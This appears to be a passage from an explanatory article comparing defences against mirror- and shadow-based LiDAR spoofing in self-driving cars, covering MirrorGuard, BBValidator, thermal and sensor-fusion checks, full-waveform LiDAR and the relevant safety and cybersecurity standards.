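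Four scans take almost half a second, and by then the planner could already be braking. MirrorGuard therefore holds back every point in the direction of a suspected mirror until it has confirmed or ruled out the mirror, and it can delete phantom points from scans taken before the confirmation. The first deletion fell on the first scan that contained the phantom in four of the nine recordings, and on the next scan in the other five.

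### Results on the Kia recordings

MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom object's points from the nine recordings. Its precision, the share of deleted points that came from a reflection, was 98.30%. It deleted 483 of 22.9 million other points.

Most of the 22.9 million points were nowhere near a mirror, so measuring the error against that total understates it. A fairer measure counts only the region behind the suspected mirrors, where the program deleted 48 of the 33,906 points that did not come from a reflection, or 0.14%, which is still low.

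The researchers also switched off parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | Phantom points removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| Without the opacity check | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Without the darkness checks | 89.2% | 97.8% |
| Position within the outline only | 96.8% | 58.4% |

The method needs more than the mirror's outline. When the program deleted every point behind a flat surface and within its outline, about four in ten deleted points were real (last row). Darkness mainly helps the program find more of the phantom.

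Some points remained after filtering, but the number of scans in which the phantom could have made the car stop fell from 41 of 85 to one. CenterPoint labelled the phantom a car in 13 scans before filtering and in none afterwards. It also detected slightly fewer real objects after filtering, 3,275 compared with 3,296.

In the 20 simulated drives past a mirror in which Autoware controlled the car, MirrorGuard prevented every stop. The car never slowed below about 2 metres per second, which was also its lowest speed on the undisturbed route. There were no collisions in five more drives with a second car behind. In each drive at 45 degrees, MirrorGuard let through a few dozen phantom points, too few for Autoware's tracker to form an object.

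The simulation is only a partly independent test of the darkness check, because the team set the brightness of the simulated phantoms from the Kia recordings. When the researchers made the phantom about twice as bright, the share of points removed fell to 89% on the recordings and 82% in simulation, but the car still did not stop in any of ten simulated drives.

MirrorGuard was also less reliable at higher speed. On a straight simulated road, it removed more than 99% of the phantom points at 20 and 30 km/h, but at 35 km/h it missed the phantom in two of ten drives because the phantom appeared in only three scans. Autoware's tracker barely registered these phantoms either, so the filter failed in the cases least likely to affect driving. Driving software that reacts after one or two scans might be more vulnerable.

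### Comparison with trained detectors

A network could also learn to recognise phantom points from labelled examples. Bouferroum and colleagues trained five published models on the Kia recordings, always leaving out the recording on which they tested them. The table gives averages over three training runs:

| Method | Phantom points removed | Precision | Time per scan, CPU | Time per scan, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
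| MirrorGuard | 96.3% | 98.3% | 59 ms | not needed |
| LMNet | 98.4% | 97.2% | 523 ms | 154 ms |
| SalsaNext | 88.8% | 99.2% | 287 ms | 19 ms |
| WeatherNet | 70.2% | 62.5% | 664 ms | 23 ms |
| LightGBM | 55.8% | 34.8% | 196 ms | not given |
| PointNet | 47.8% | 43.8% | 618 ms | not given |

LMNet is about as accurate as MirrorGuard under these conditions. But at a mirror angle outside its training range, LMNet removed only 50% of the phantom points on average, while MirrorGuard removed 96.6% in the same recordings.

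The models trained on simulated data failed on the real recordings, where at most 3% of the points that any of them deleted were phantom points. MirrorGuard's result on these recordings was the same even with thresholds set in the simulator.

This is a good argument for using physical rules when examples are scarce. It is weaker evidence against trained models in general, because each model tested learned from only seven recordings at the same junction. A company with a large fleet could collect far more examples of reflections.

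The speed advantage also depends on the hardware. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second leaves 100 milliseconds to process each scan, and MirrorGuard finished 98.9% of scans within that time on a server processor. None of the trained models did this on the same processor, but SalsaNext was three times as fast as MirrorGuard when it ran on a powerful graphics processor. Most self-driving cars carry graphics processors or similar chips, though their other software also uses them.

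### Delayed points and untested conditions

Holding points back causes a delay. In the simulated drives past the mirror, points in suspect directions reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for all the others. In 0.73 seconds, the car travels 4.1 metres at 20 km/h and 6.1 metres at 30 km/h.

The delay affects everything in those directions, including a real pedestrian who steps in front of the suspected mirror. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car at 20 km/h needs about 3.3 metres to stop once the points reach the driving software. Including the distance it travels before then, it would stop after about 7.4 metres, compared with about 4 metres for a pedestrian in any other direction.

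On average, MirrorGuard held back only 4.9% of the points in the real recordings, and none in the simulated drives without a mirror. The benefit of the delay is also modest. The program removed 96.31% of the phantom points with it and would have removed 94.92% without it. A developer might reasonably decide that the extra 1.4 percentage points don't justify the delay.

The evidence from real mirrors covers one junction, one LiDAR model and the same mirror tiles on a white board. The team overlaps with the one behind the original attack, so no independent group has checked the result. The researchers also based the limits for one of the extra checks on the published characteristics of that attack. The method still removed 94.1% of the phantom points with that check and another switched off, so it does not depend heavily on those limits.

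MirrorGuard does not address hidden objects, because it only deletes points. It also does not cover curved or moving mirrors, or reflections that bounce off a second shiny surface. The team did not test it in rain, fog or darkness.

Glass façades and wet roads are probably the most important gap, because vehicles encounter them every day. The opacity check works only if nothing real is visible through the surface, but a person waiting behind a glass bus shelter can be seen through it. If the program mistook the glass for a mirror, only the remaining checks, mainly darkness, would keep it from deleting the person.

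The only evidence on this point is reassuring but limited. The team ran MirrorGuard on two public recordings of city driving (459 scans in total), in which the car passed a row of shops and some reflective street furniture. The program deleted nothing from the car's path. Elsewhere, it deleted points in three places, all from real, dark objects.

### Counting the points in a box

The false car in the Shadow Hack attack needs a different countermeasure because it results from missing ground points. Kobayashi and colleagues developed a program, BBValidator, that relies on the detected box being almost empty. It raises the bottom of each detected box slightly to exclude the road surface, counts the LiDAR points that remain inside, and discards the detection if there are too few.

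BBValidator was tested on 111 scans in which the attack had fooled PointPillars. It rejected the false car in all 111 when it raised the bounding box by 5 centimetres and required at least eight points. Without raising the box, it had to require at least 19 points to get the same result, because some ground points counted towards the total.

BBValidator only removes detections, so it cannot create new false alarms, but it could remove real cars. To measure this, the researchers compared the detector's average precision on ordinary KITTI scans with and without the check. Average precision combines the share of real cars a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. It was 77.29 without BBValidator and changed by less than 0.02 at every setting.

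This loss is surprisingly small, given that about a tenth of the cars labelled in KITTI contain ten or fewer points. PointPillars probably missed most of those cars anyway, so BBValidator had few correct detections of them to discard. But an average over thousands of cars can hide a serious loss in a rare situation. For example, BBValidator will discard a correct report of a car that is briefly out of sight behind a lorry.

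The team saw a hint of this problem when it combined PointPillars with a camera detector and approached real vehicles. At high thresholds, the LiDAR detector occasionally missed a vehicle, but the camera detected them every time, so the combined system missed none. The camera might compensate less reliably at night.

BBValidator would not stop the Kia tests' phantoms, which contained about 100 points per scan. MirrorGuard can't restore missing ground points. A car would need both programs to cover both attacks, and nobody has published a test of the two together.

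### Checking LiDAR against other sensors

A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off instead of reflected laser light. Yahia and colleagues added a small one, a FLIR One, to their test car. Where the LiDAR reported a phantom vehicle, the thermal image showed nothing warmer or cooler than the surrounding ground. But the mirror that hid the traffic cone stood out as a cool rectangle against the warm asphalt. The thermal camera therefore helped with hidden objects, which MirrorGuard is not designed to detect.

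The researchers show an image of each situation but give no detection rates. They warn that hot weather can remove the contrast between an object and its background, that thermal cameras have too little resolution for small or distant mirrors, and that rain and dirt can cover the lens.

Using a thermal camera to overrule the LiDAR would also be risky. A mattress or ladder that has lain on the road for an hour may be the same temperature as the asphalt, so a lack of thermal contrast does not prove that the road is clear. The camera is better suited to finding suspicious surfaces.

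Most self-driving cars with LiDAR already have ordinary cameras. Yahia and colleagues suggest a "fusion consistency monitor", which would raise an alarm when the LiDAR detects an object that the camera does not, or the other way round. The car could then give the detection less weight or slow down until the sensors agreed. Yahia and colleagues describe the monitor only as a concept.

Sensors often disagree even when there is no attack. A camera can miss a real pedestrian in the dark that the LiDAR detects, and a simple monitor would reject the detection as false. If such disagreements occurred once per hour of driving and mirror attacks once per million hours, a monitor that flagged every disagreement would raise about a million false alarms for each correct one, even if it caught every attack. A monitor therefore can't safely treat every disagreement as an attack, and would have to account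 for the lighting, the distance and each sensor's weaknesses.

Yahia and colleagues also assume that the phantom appears only in the LiDAR data. But the camera also sees a car in the mirror, in the same direction as the phantom, and cameras measure distance poorly. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Duke University research with injected laser light suggests that systems combining LiDAR and cameras can recognise false points that are far out of place, but that a few false points just in front of or behind a real object can still confuse them. The monitor might therefore miss a phantom, because both sensors detect a car in that direction.

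### Getting more information from each pulse

An ordinary LiDAR records how the strength of the returning light changes over time but reports only the strongest peak or the strongest few. A sensor that reports two echoes per pulse could sometimes detect both the mirror and the phantom. In the earlier example of a parked car reflected in a mirror, it would report echoes from 6 metres and 9 metres in the same direction, which would show that the beam had hit something before reaching the car.

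Bouferroum and colleagues expect such sensors to provide more direct evidence of a mirror, but they have not tested this. A clean mirror may return too little light for the first echo to register. Window glass with a real object behind it can produce the same pair of echoes, so the software must still distinguish glass from mirrors.

Full-waveform LiDAR records the entire returning light signal. Ikeda and colleagues modified a sensor to save 700 measurements for each pulse, about one nanosecond apart, or 15 centimetres of distance. They then trained a neural network, first to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled recordings and then to label every peak as an object, glass, a phantom or noise.

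The complete method removed 91.8% of the phantom points in the test scans. The preliminary training contributed little, since the network removed 90.0% without it. With the three strongest echoes per pulse, a detector reported 67.9% of the phantoms near glass as pedestrians. After the network cleaned the data, the detector reported 1.34% of them as pedestrians.

The 91.8% is the share of phantom points the network removed, and it doesn't account for real points deleted by mistake. Localisation improved after the cleaning, which suggests that the network kept most of the points on walls and other fixed surfaces.

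This is the best evidence so far that software can deal with ordinary glass, which was the main thing missing from the tests of MirrorGuard. But the researchers collected the data in clear weather, and the pedestrian test used only 102 frames. The network might also need new examples to recognise reflections in silvered mirrors.

The method would also be harder to install than MirrorGuard, which needs only a software update, at least in principle. Commercial LiDARs usually don't provide the full waveform, so Ikeda and colleagues had to extract it from the sensor's internal electronics. One frame contains about 143 million values (512 × 400 directions with 700 measurements each), while MirrorGuard processes roughly 100,000 points per scan.

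Access to the raw signal may also help with retroreflectors. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (Gump, Henley and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in compact LiDARs that have no moving parts and use a grid of light-sensitive pixels. Light from a very bright or retroreflective surface can scatter inside the sensor and reach pixels that should have stayed dark. The sensor then reports phantom objects in other directions, or misses real objects there, even though the light travelled straight to the surface and back.

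A mirror filter might miss these phantoms, because they do not lie behind a reflective surface. Gump and colleagues model how light spreads inside the sensor and correct the signal before it becomes a point cloud. They report that the method substantially reduced severe glare on real hardware, and say it works with unmodified commercial sensors.

### A road condition or an attack?

Two sets of rules could require a manufacturer to consider mirrors, and the choice between them depends on why the mirror is there.

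ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's equipment works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Developers who follow it identify conditions that could trigger such a hazard and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Glass façades, polished lorries and traffic mirrors at blind junctions are good examples of these conditions, because drivers can expect to meet them. The standard does not cover cybersecurity threats.

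UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess and manage cybersecurity risks before a new type of vehicle can go on sale in places that apply the regulation, such as the EU and Japan. It probably covers a mirror that someone has set up to stop a car, although the attacker never touches the car's software or sends it a signal. Because the regulation focuses on threats to a vehicle's electronics and data, a manufacturer could conceivably argue that a roadside mirror is outside its scope.

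A mirror can produce the same LiDAR data whether or not it is part of an attack, and the car has to respond safely without knowing anyone's intentions. A manufacturer therefore has good reason to test with mirrors under ISO 21448 even if it considers an attack unlikely. Neither document prescribes a specific mirror test, so the manufacturer has to decide which surfaces, angles and speeds to include.
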